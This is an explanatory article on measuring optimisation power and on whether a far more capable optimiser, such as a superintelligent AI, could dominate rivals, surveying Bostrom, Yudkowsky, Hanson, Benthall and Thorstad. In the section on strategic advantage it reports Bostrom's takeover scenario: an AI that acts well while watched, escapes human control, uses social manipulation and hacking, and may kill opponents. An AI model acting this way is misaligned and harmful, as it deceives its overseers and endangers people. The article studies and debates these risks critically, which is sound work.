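# Can a far more capable optimiser dominate its rivals? What optimisation theory says

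## What it means for one optimiser to dominate others

An optimiser is a process that searches a set of possibilities and brings about ones that rank high by some goal. Examples include a person planning a week, a firm designing a product, a program playing chess, and natural selection. Optimisers differ enormously in ability, and since the early 2000s writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if one pulled far ahead of the rest. The usual candidate is a superintelligent AI, a machine much better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. It might outcompete everyone else, or its rivals might compete successfully, and people disagree about whether humanity could expect a good future in either case. They disagree partly over facts and partly because the word "dominate" covers several different things.

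### Search spaces and objective functions

Suppose a traveller is packing a suitcase and has twenty items to choose from. Each item is either packed or left behind, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to pack. This set of possibilities is the search space. To tell good packings from bad ones, the traveller could add up how useful each packed item will be on the trip and give zero to any combination over the airline's weight limit. A rule like this, which gives each possibility a score, is an objective function. The traveller, who puts items in and takes them out, is the optimiser.

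Natural selection searches the set of possible gene combinations through copying, random mutation and unequal survival, without anyone doing the choosing. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become common, so the number of offspring serves as a score that nobody specified. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes both human intelligence and natural selection as processes that hit very small targets in a very large search space. He adds that the description is an approximation, because neither people nor evolution has fully consistent preferences.

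Almost anything could count as an optimiser on a loose enough reading, even a stone if its goal is taken to be lying still, so the label needs a test. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes calling a process an optimiser when its goal is a better guide to what will happen than its inner workings are. For example, an ordinary player facing Deep Blue, the chess program that IBM built in the 1990s, can be very confident that the machine will win without being able to predict its moves.

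### Optimisation power in bits

The same 2008 essay contains a way to put a number on how much optimising has taken place. Rank every possibility from best to worst by the optimiser's own goal. Count those at least as good as the result it reached, and divide by the size of the whole search space. The quotient is the share of the space that would have been just as good or better, which is also the chance that a blind draw would do as well. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

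optimisation power = −log2 (possibilities at least as good as the result ÷ all possibilities)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each additional bit means the share is half as large. If the traveller finds the single best packing, the share is 1 in 1,048,576 and the optimisation power is 20 bits. The packing ranked 1,024th gives a share of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits. A packing in the middle of the ranking gives 1 bit, and a traveller who tossed a coin for each item would do at least that well half the time.

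Counting works when there are finitely many possibilities and no reason to treat some as more likely than others. For other cases, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, replaces the count with the probability that a result at least this good would have occurred without the optimiser's intervention. Two bits then mean that this probability was one in four. Almost nobody can calculate such figures outside small formal problems. Yudkowsky concedes this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) and offers the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

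### What the measure leaves out

Bits measure how rare a result is, which may not match how much it is worth. Suppose one of the twenty items is the traveller's passport, and a quarter of all packings both include it and pass the weight limit. Landing anywhere in that quarter takes 2 bits, and those 2 bits determine whether the traveller can go on holiday. The other 18 bits settle lesser choices, such as whether to pack a second jumper or a third book. The formula doesn't capture this difference in value because it uses only the ranking of the possibilities, not how much better one is than another.

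Repairs have proved awkward. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries one that scores an optimiser by how much of the value expected by default, measured above the worst case, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one it reached. But anyone can drive the score towards zero by adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening to the list of outcomes. Nearly all the expected value then comes from avoiding the catastrophe, even though it was never going to happen. The review ends without a replacement that its authors are happy with.

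The measure also leaves out the resources used. A program that tried all 1,048,576 packings would score 20 bits, and so would a traveller who saw the answer in a minute. A reader commenting on *Optimization* pointed out that if time, trials and resources are ignored, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's essay had already suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used and reserving the word "intelligence" for the result. By that standard evolution is stupid, since human engineers need vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. The division is hard to carry out, because time, energy, money and accumulated knowledge have no common unit.

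Estimating the "chance of doing this well without the optimiser" also requires a baseline, which is a description of the world with the optimiser removed. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, could not find a principled way to define one. The result depends on whether the matter that made up the optimiser is treated as gone or as still there but inert. One commenter on the 2023 review observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person with the same wish scores very differently depending on location.

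For comparing unequal optimisers, the most important limitation of measuring in bits may be that every problem has a maximum score. No one can score more than 20 bits on the suitcase problem, so a patient traveller and a superintelligence that both find the best packing get the same score, even though one is far more capable. Yudkowsky himself declined to equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain, and used the term for efficient optimisation across many. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) also points to the gap between the informal idea and a usable mathematical definition, and reports finding no definition of optimisation power in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It recommends turning to computational complexity theory and combinatorial optimisation, where theorems on search already exist.

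### Three senses of domination

A figure of twenty bits describes one optimiser, one goal and one search space, and the formula has no term for a rival. "Dominating others" involves at least one more party and can mean three things.

General superiority means doing better than rivals across a whole class of problems. It compares only results, so the rivals need never meet, just as two students can sit the same hundred examinations in different cities. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes a similar definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

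Head-to-head domination means reliably beating each rival in direct contests, where each party's result depends on what the other does. Control means determining what happens, regardless of what the rivals want.

These are separate qualities. The definitions don't imply that enough general superiority brings victory in every contest, or that enough victories bring control. Suppose a mathematician outdoes her neighbour on every problem anyone can set. They play rock-paper-scissors, and the neighbour picks each throw by rolling a hidden die, with equal chances of rock, paper and scissors. Whatever the mathematician throws, she can expect to win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, so her general superiority gives her no advantage in this game.

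In some contests, no competitor dominates. *Optimization* mentions a pattern from evolutionary biology in which one gene variant beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Variants in such a cycle can't be ranked by strength, so none of them can be called the strongest.

Chess shows that winning contests is different from having control. Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov later wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Today's programs play much better chess with much less computing power, as Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue*. A modern engine beats every human alive but controls nothing. People decide when it runs, own the machine it runs on, and can unplug it even when it is winning.

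Control can also exist without the other two kinds of domination. A king may be worse than all his ministers at chess and arithmetic and still command the army. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from cases like this that games such as Go and Diplomacy isolate and reward strategic reasoning, while power in the world comes more from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

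Chess is an easy example, though, because winning earns only a point on a scoresheet and no control over anything else. When the contest is over money, territory or weapons, the winner of one round may enter the next with more of what decides it, so head-to-head domination is more likely to bring control. How much more likely is an empirical question that a definition can't settle.

### Singletons, decisive advantages and friendly outcomes

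Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) describes a lesser "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not necessarily to achieve world domination.

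A decisive strategic advantage is something one party holds over others, and using it is one way to create a singleton. Bostrom also counts as singletons a democratic world republic, a world whose inhabitants have all come to share the same basic values, and a world where everyone has adopted the same self-enforcing moral code. None of these requires one party to have defeated the others. A singleton could also contain a wide variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

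A friendly outcome is a long-run future that goes well by human values. The term "friendly" comes from early writing on "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people, and it later caused a misunderstanding. In November 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

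A few days later Hanson listed factors that let one competitor finish far ahead of the rest. He worded the list so that an innovation counted as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate all others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used "unfriendly" to describe an agent's ultimate values and its behaviour. A mind more powerful than any other that neither kills people nor orders them about could be perfectly friendly in his sense. Hanson apologised and changed the sentence. Whether one competitor dominates is a separate question from whether the outcome is friendly.

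If one optimiser can gain control, the future depends on that optimiser's goals, and others may have no chance to correct it. Bostrom compares this with a world of many states, where a country that goes wrong may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration, suffer invasion or copy a more successful neighbour. A singleton with bad goals would have no competitors to correct it in these ways, so a friendly outcome requires the winner to have good goals before it gains control.

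If no optimiser can gain control, the outcome depends largely on competition rather than on any single set of goals. It then matters how much competitive performance an optimiser gives up by respecting human values. If it gives up a lot, it may lose ground to optimisers that don't respect them. Bostrom's case for a good singleton starts from this problem, since a world of many independent powers may be unable to stop arms races or evolutionary pressures that favour bad ways of living.

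In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, which a reader transcribed in the comments to Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro favoured a large ecology of intelligent machines and humans under a shared constitution. He said humans would probably be too slow to monitor the machines, but the machines could monitor each other, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. The plan works only if the law-abiding members together are strong enough to stop any violator, however capable.

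## The case that a far more capable optimiser would dominate

Yudkowsky's essays of 2008 give reasons to think that one machine could become too capable for an alliance like Omohundro's to stop, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, works out how such a lead could turn into control of the world. Their reasoning fits into five premises and a conclusion:

1. One optimiser can be better than another across the wide range of problems that the real world poses, and a machine could be far better than any person or organisation. (See "Whether any optimiser can be better in general".)
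2. Computational hardness doesn't cap this advantage. Even where nobody can find the best answer, today's methods leave plenty of room for better ones. (See "Whether hard combinatorial problems limit the advantage".)
3. Extra search and self-improvement go on bringing large gains well past the human level. (See "How much extra search and self-improvement buy".)
4. Weaker rivals can't defend themselves against a much more capable opponent, even by joining forces. (See "How much stronger a player must be to beat every weaker one" and "What contests between unequal players have shown".)
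5. A lead compounds. Each gain in money, hardware or technology makes the next one easier, so the leader pulls away before anyone can catch up. (See "When an advantage grows into control".)

Conclusion: an optimiser that gets far enough ahead can take control, whatever its rivals want.

Premises 1 to 3 would establish general superiority. Premise 4 adds head-to-head domination, and premise 5 turns that into control.

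### Evolution and human design

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky observes that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. A million years contains about 365 million afternoons, so the human search is more than a hundred million times faster in calendar time.

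He attributes the gap to how each process originated. Natural selection began by accident and nothing had tuned it beforehand, whereas the human brain is an optimiser that natural selection improved over millions of years.

Speed is only part of the difference. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can work out how to build what the other does. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. In Yudkowsky's account, animal brains therefore couldn't produce a wide range of designs, as evolution could, and their products didn't grow more complex over time, as evolution's did. Human brains can do both, because people invent many kinds of thing and pass their skills on through language and writing.

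This comparison makes it plausible that a new kind of search could outpace human thought as human thought outpaced evolution, but it doesn't establish how large the gap would be. A program with a hundred parts is far simpler than a cat, which no engineer knows how to design. The programmer's afternoon of work also depends on decades of work by the people who built the computer and wrote the programming language.

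Bostrom also uses human history to argue that intelligence brings power. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have somewhat better brains, and that advantage has compounded over the generations. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Bostrom cites an estimate that humans appropriate 24% of the planet's net primary production (roughly, the new plant growth available to feed everything else). He adds that technology is far from its physical limits. He thinks a machine much more intelligent than people could be extremely powerful, because it could accumulate knowledge faster, invent sooner and plan better.

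*Superintelligence 8*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He objects that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a machine and people to be like the gap between people and mice, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

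A comment under the same post questions whether general intelligence made humans powerful, since they may have just become better at storing and sharing information. The commenter grants that an AI may well have this ability too, but then the human example supports building machines that communicate well more directly than it supports building brilliant individual minds. Human history shows that some mental changes bring enormous power, but not that every increase in intelligence does.

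### Optimisers that improve their own search

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky's *New report* introduces his paper on this idea, called the intelligence explosion. His 2008 essay argues that the process would differ from all earlier optimisation.

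The essay separates an optimiser from the things it produces. Cats are a product of natural selection but don't redesign it. Scientists produce theories and machines using brains that have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. In both cases the products improve while the process that makes them stays nearly the same.

There have been exceptions, which Yudkowsky considers important enough to mark the epochs of history. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction changed the way natural selection itself works. Writing and science improved the way people think, although their effect on the brain was shallow. Training in the scientific method can't turn just anyone into Einstein, and it would do nothing for a chimpanzee.

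Yudkowsky pictures the search for better designs as someone leaping from island to island. Good islands tend to lie near even better ones, so progress speeds up, but the jumper's legs, which stand for the search method, never change. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite the program that does its searching, use the improved program to find a further improvement, and repeat. A weak AI would gain nothing from this ability because it wouldn't know how to make itself better.

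In the comments on her post about decisive strategic advantage, Grace asked why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when money, which people can also invest to get more, usually grows at a steady exponential rate. One reader replied that improving one's own mental design would be an entirely new field of investment. The reader added that modern economic growth looks steady to people living through it but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

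Self-improvement could also slow down. If each equal step in ability took twice as much work as the one before, the tenth step would take 512 times as much as the first. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection acted with roughly constant strength on the line that led to humans, and the time needed for each step doesn't seem to have grown exponentially.

That is thin evidence for such a large claim. Nobody can measure whether the steps were equal, and a result about natural selection in apes may not apply to a program editing its own code. Yudkowsky himself describes his argument as reasoning by analogy, which can at best give qualitative predictions. Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how fast the returns fall, which is a mathematical question.

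### From a lead in capability to a decisive strategic advantage

Even a machine that improved itself rapidly would begin without an army, a bank account or legal authority, but Bostrom argues that it could acquire the skills to get them. He says an ability is within a system's "indirect reach" if the system can build it for itself. For example, an AI that was good at programming but poor at politics could use its programming skill to develop political judgement.

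Bostrom picks out six skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control, and calls them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each would be for:

| Skill | Use in gaining control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, directing people's actions and escaping human control |
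| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any single government might still not qualify. A machine with all six superpowers would almost certainly win, but that follows largely from the definition, and it is harder to show that a machine could get them.

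His scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI", which becomes increasingly useful in improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI develops whichever superpowers it lacks. Next it prepares in secret, behaving well while people are watching and escaping their control if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

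Bostrom's route depends on timing, because a rival close behind could go through the same phases. According to a reader's notes on Bostrom's fifth chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), a lead of months might be enough to deal with potential challengers. But Grace points out that until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace.

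The lead would also have to be very large. Readers of Grace's post discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this too strict, since a project might need to outmatch only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's.

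Christiano nonetheless agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. A sudden change in which economic activities matter most could have the same effect. If AI research quickly grew from a small part of the economy to the largest, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without rapid changes, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, so much of Bostrom's case depends on such changes happening quickly.

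World domination is also harder to achieve than mass destruction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack can overturn. A state that could destroy its enemies' cities wouldn't have such a position if the survivors could rebuild and strike back.

### Better than the rivals, though not optimal

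The winner of a contest only has to be better than its rivals, not the best possible. In the suitcase problem, a packing ranked 256th out of 1,048,576 beats one ranked 1,024th, even though 255 packings are better than both. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative to what rivals can do.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, for example, beats every human player but still has weaknesses. The discussion of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions composed chess problems that run for a couple of hundred moves. A person can see the solution because every move is forced, but the engine fails to find it among the possible continuations. Knowing about this weakness doesn't help a human beat Stockfish in an ordinary game.

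This matters for problems that are too hard for anyone to solve exactly. A delivery company can undercut a competitor by finding a shorter route than the competitor has found, even if it isn't the shortest possible. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this point in replying to the claim that computational complexity will keep AI weak. But the advantage can't be larger than the headroom, the gap between what existing methods achieve and the best possible result. If the competitor's routes are already within 1% of the shortest, even a perfect planner can save no more than about 1% of the distance.

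A small difference in skill may decide a contest. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story about chess, a player called Mr. Humman says that an opponent with three times his experience isn't three times as likely to win, because the most important lessons come first and later games add little. A young woman then asks whether he would bet a lot of money on beating this opponent. He refuses because he thinks he would probably lose.

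Mr. Humman can be right about diminishing returns and still lose most of his games, because an opponent who chooses slightly better on each of forty moves can gain enough to win. Chess suits the argument unusually well because both sides start with equal forces and the game involves no luck. The story doesn't show how much a skill advantage counts when one side starts with more resources or luck plays a large part.

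### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The five premises concern what an optimiser could do, but what it would choose to do depends on its goals. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers these in separate theses. One is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Another is that an agent's abilities don't determine its final goals.

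Bostrom compares the situation with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have threatened or launched a first strike against any country that tried to build its own, as Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated. In 1946 it instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and placed nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan because he expected the Soviet Union to be outvoted, and an arms race followed.

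Bostrom then asks whether the things that restrain a human organisation would also restrain an AI:

- People value extra resources less as they get more. A state won't usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI might have goals that make such gambles attractive.
- People often follow moral rules or aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one. An AI might do neither.
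- Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and this uncertainty discourages people from starting them. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly.
- Conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the other twenty-five. A single unified AI has no such problem.
- Conquest is expensive. The human and political costs of a nuclear war would have been enormous even under the American monopoly, but a state that could disarm every other country at the press of a button would face far lower costs.

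Most of these points show only that restraint isn't guaranteed. Designers might still succeed in giving an AI moral rules or modest goals, and a system made up of many agents with different aims could also have the conspirators' problem. The point about cost is stronger, because it also applies to human leaders. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that superintelligence would be a decisive advantage in the same sense as a nuclear monopoly. Whoever got it first would have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps to bring about a bloodless regime change.

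Bostrom doesn't regard every such use as bad. He isn't sure that anyone would have a convincing moral objection if the leader persuaded other countries to disarm and set up a fair and effective world government.

### The 2025 restatement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, their central claim is that, by default, humans will build superhuman AI and lose control of it. The losing rival in this argument is humanity as a whole. According to the publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with people, and a superintelligence "would crush us" if it came to a fight.

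The book addresses several of the premises directly. *Resources for Chapter 1*, a page on its website headed "Humanity's Special Power", says the chapter covers whether there is a practical limit to how smart something can get. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could threaten people while stuck inside a computer, and whether even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The page also warns that trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs would be risky.

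Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion with much more confidence than Bostrom, who wrote in the preface to his book that many of its points were probably wrong. A review in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls their central thesis unproven. It says they leave questions open, including whether an AI with goals opposed to human ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

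## The case that rivals would hold their own

The case for domination needs all five of its premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. Some critics point to problems so hard that no known method solves every case quickly (see "Whether hard combinatorial problems limit the advantage"). Four other arguments don't depend on such problems. They concern how improvements spread, what a machine gains by rewriting itself, how long rapid growth lasts, and how much better a machine could be than people with their own AI tools.

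### Improvements spread across an economy

Hanson accepts that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but he doubts that one project could leave the others far behind. His argument has three premises:

1. A system becomes capable mainly by accumulating many small, useful parts. A few deep insights into its overall design matter much less.
2. Developers can buy, copy or share most of these parts.
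3. The parts come from a large community, so no single project produces more than a small share of them.

If all three are true, everyone soon shares a leader's gains. This contradicts premise 5 of the opposing case, that a lead compounds until nobody can catch up.

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson calls the small parts of a system its "content" and the overall design its "architecture". A program's medical facts would be content, and its general method for drawing conclusions from facts would be architecture. He says loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups whose shared standards let them pool improvements.

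Hanson's test case is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who he thinks came closer than anyone else to running a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

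Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart failed but blames weak feedback. He thinks the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. The computer mouse, like writing and science, leaves the brain itself mostly unchanged.

Hanson also works out what the opposing view would require. Twenty deep insights into AI design, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next, would together make the system 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. Hanson says this would still be nowhere near enough, but that depends on how small the project is at the start. Grace's readers discussed an estimate that a team with a billion dollars would need a factor of only 10,000.

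Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from one of Hanson's books that gives fifteen reasons to doubt that a small team's AI could overtake the world. Hanson writes that architecture has made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research, and that better algorithms seem to have followed better hardware. Like the reader who questioned Bostrom's use of human history, he thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims than he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed.

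Yudkowsky's main objection is that AI systems can't easily trade what they learn. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time may each form a concept of it, but if their designs differ, neither can use the other's concept. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then converge, because commercial developers have good reason to follow standards. Yudkowsky was describing the AI research of 2008, and the barrier would last only as long as developers kept using incompatible designs.

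He also argued that sharing discoveries might not be enough to stop one competitor from dominating. With some technologies, progress is smooth and nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep secrets. With others, a competitor who hoards discoveries can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. A third group has what he called "upward cliffs", where one further discovery lets its owner take over the world, however much everyone shared before. He put AI in this third group, and Hanson answered that he was still waiting for an argument that it belonged there.

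By 2023 Hanson put the probability of an AI takeover of this kind well below 1%. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he says the scenario needs a technology that advances in very large jumps, improves abilities broadly and stays secret within one project for a long time. Each of these is rare, so all three together should be rarer still. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But they may not be independent, since a large and broadly useful advance gives its owner a strong reason to keep it secret. Hanson's scenario also includes the AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so his figure is not simply the chance that one project pulls ahead.

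*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises Hanson's use of past growth to predict the effects of AI. It compares this to predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity, where the sensible method is to work out what the explosion would do rather than extend a trend. That is a fair objection to relying on trends alone, but Hanson's claim about small, shared improvements is also an account of how progress works.

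Even if Hanson is right, humans may not hold their own. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that they won't collectively leave humans behind. He thought AIs could easily agree to exclude humans, who would be slow and contribute nothing. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that attacking humans would put those institutions at risk. History only partly supports this argument, because many states have protected their citizens' property while taking land from outsiders.

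### What a machine can gain by rewriting itself

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He attacks premise 3, that self-improvement goes on bringing large gains. He starts with Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence:

rate of growth in intelligence = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

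Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the design effort "optimization power", but it is a different quantity from the one measured in bits.

Let I stand for the system's intelligence. Suppose the effort is aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b comes from outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, the rate of growth is (aI + b) ÷ k. A more intelligent system then improves faster, and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance might also rise with intelligence, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance is cI + d, the formula becomes:

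rate of growth = (aI + b) ÷ (cI + d)

As I increases, this rate approaches a ÷ c. For example, if a is 2 and b, c, d and k are all 1, the rates of growth at intelligence levels 1, 9 and 99 are 3, 19 and 199 with constant recalcitrance, but 1.5, 1.9 and 1.99 with rising recalcitrance.

Suppose a leader starts with an intelligence of 99 and a follower with 9, and both face rising recalcitrance. Each gains nearly 2 points per unit of time, so after 1,000 units they are at about 2,100 and 2,000. The leader began eleven times as intelligent as the follower and is now only about 5% ahead. With constant recalcitrance, the leader would stay roughly ten times ahead. For the ratio to keep widening under the same formula, recalcitrance would have to fall as intelligence rose.

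To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction. He argues that becoming more intelligent in any field partly means predicting it better, so if prediction is hard to improve, there will be no intelligence explosion. He models the machine as a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the data arrive. P(D|H) is the probability of seeing data D if H is true, and P(D) is the probability of seeing D averaged over all the hypotheses. The result, P(H|D), is the probability of H given the data.

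Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and dark clouds appear on 90% of rainy mornings and 30% of dry ones. On a morning with dark clouds, the chance of rain is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 43%. A machine that did this calculation a million times faster would still get 43%. To predict rain more accurately, it would need more evidence, such as a barometer reading.

Benthall identifies four ways to improve such a predictor:

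| What improves | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Nothing is more accurate than a perfect calculation |
| Speed | The hardware sets a maximum |
| Prior | The machine can't improve it intelligently without data |
| Data | No known limit, but the machine has to get data from the world |

He concludes that a machine could gain only a limited amount by rewriting its own program. It would mainly need better data and faster hardware, and if these became harder to obtain, its growth would slow. He therefore expects many systems to compete for resources, rather than one to take control, and thinks that regulating hardware and data storage may matter more than designing algorithms.

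The weakness of this argument is that it establishes a limit without showing how far real predictors are from it. Exact calculation with Bayes' rule is impossible in most real problems. For example, 300 yes-or-no facts have 2^300 possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Every real predictor has to approximate, and a better approximation might extract much more from the same data. Yudkowsky made a similar point about speed in 2008, noting that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.

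Some contests also require very little new data. Chess players see the same board and know the same rules, so a player whose only advantage is better calculation can win every game. And a machine that was already good at making money or hacking could acquire data and computers. Benthall doesn't estimate how hard that would be, and he lists the recalcitrance of data as unknown. He calls his argument "not decisive", which seems right. It gives a good reason to doubt that a machine could improve indefinitely while isolated from the outside world, but the machine in Bostrom's scenario isn't isolated.

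### Five doubts about runaway growth

Benthall shows that growth slows if recalcitrance rises. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad offers evidence that recalcitrance usually rises. He argues against an intelligence explosion and, like Benthall, denies premise 3, though he grants that machines may come close to human intelligence.

Growth would have to be extremely fast. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

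Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that machine intelligence could grow so fast for so long:

1. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Such growth would be so unusual that a few suggestive considerations can't make it likely.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
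3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If a job takes 100 hours and a machine can speed up only 90 of them, the job will always take at least 10 hours.
4. Growth meets physical limits. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat if too much power goes through them.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

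He then argues that the leading defences of rapid growth don't overcome these doubts. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability let him invent a computer when an average person would have invented nothing important.

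Thorstad objects that one example from the start of computing can't show that the pattern will continue after the easy discoveries are gone. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

Thorstad argues that some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are plausible but too weak to establish the conclusion. For instance, a machine might well improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and hasn't become superintelligent. Other reasons, he argues, mostly restate the hope that a single insight into software could produce superintelligence.

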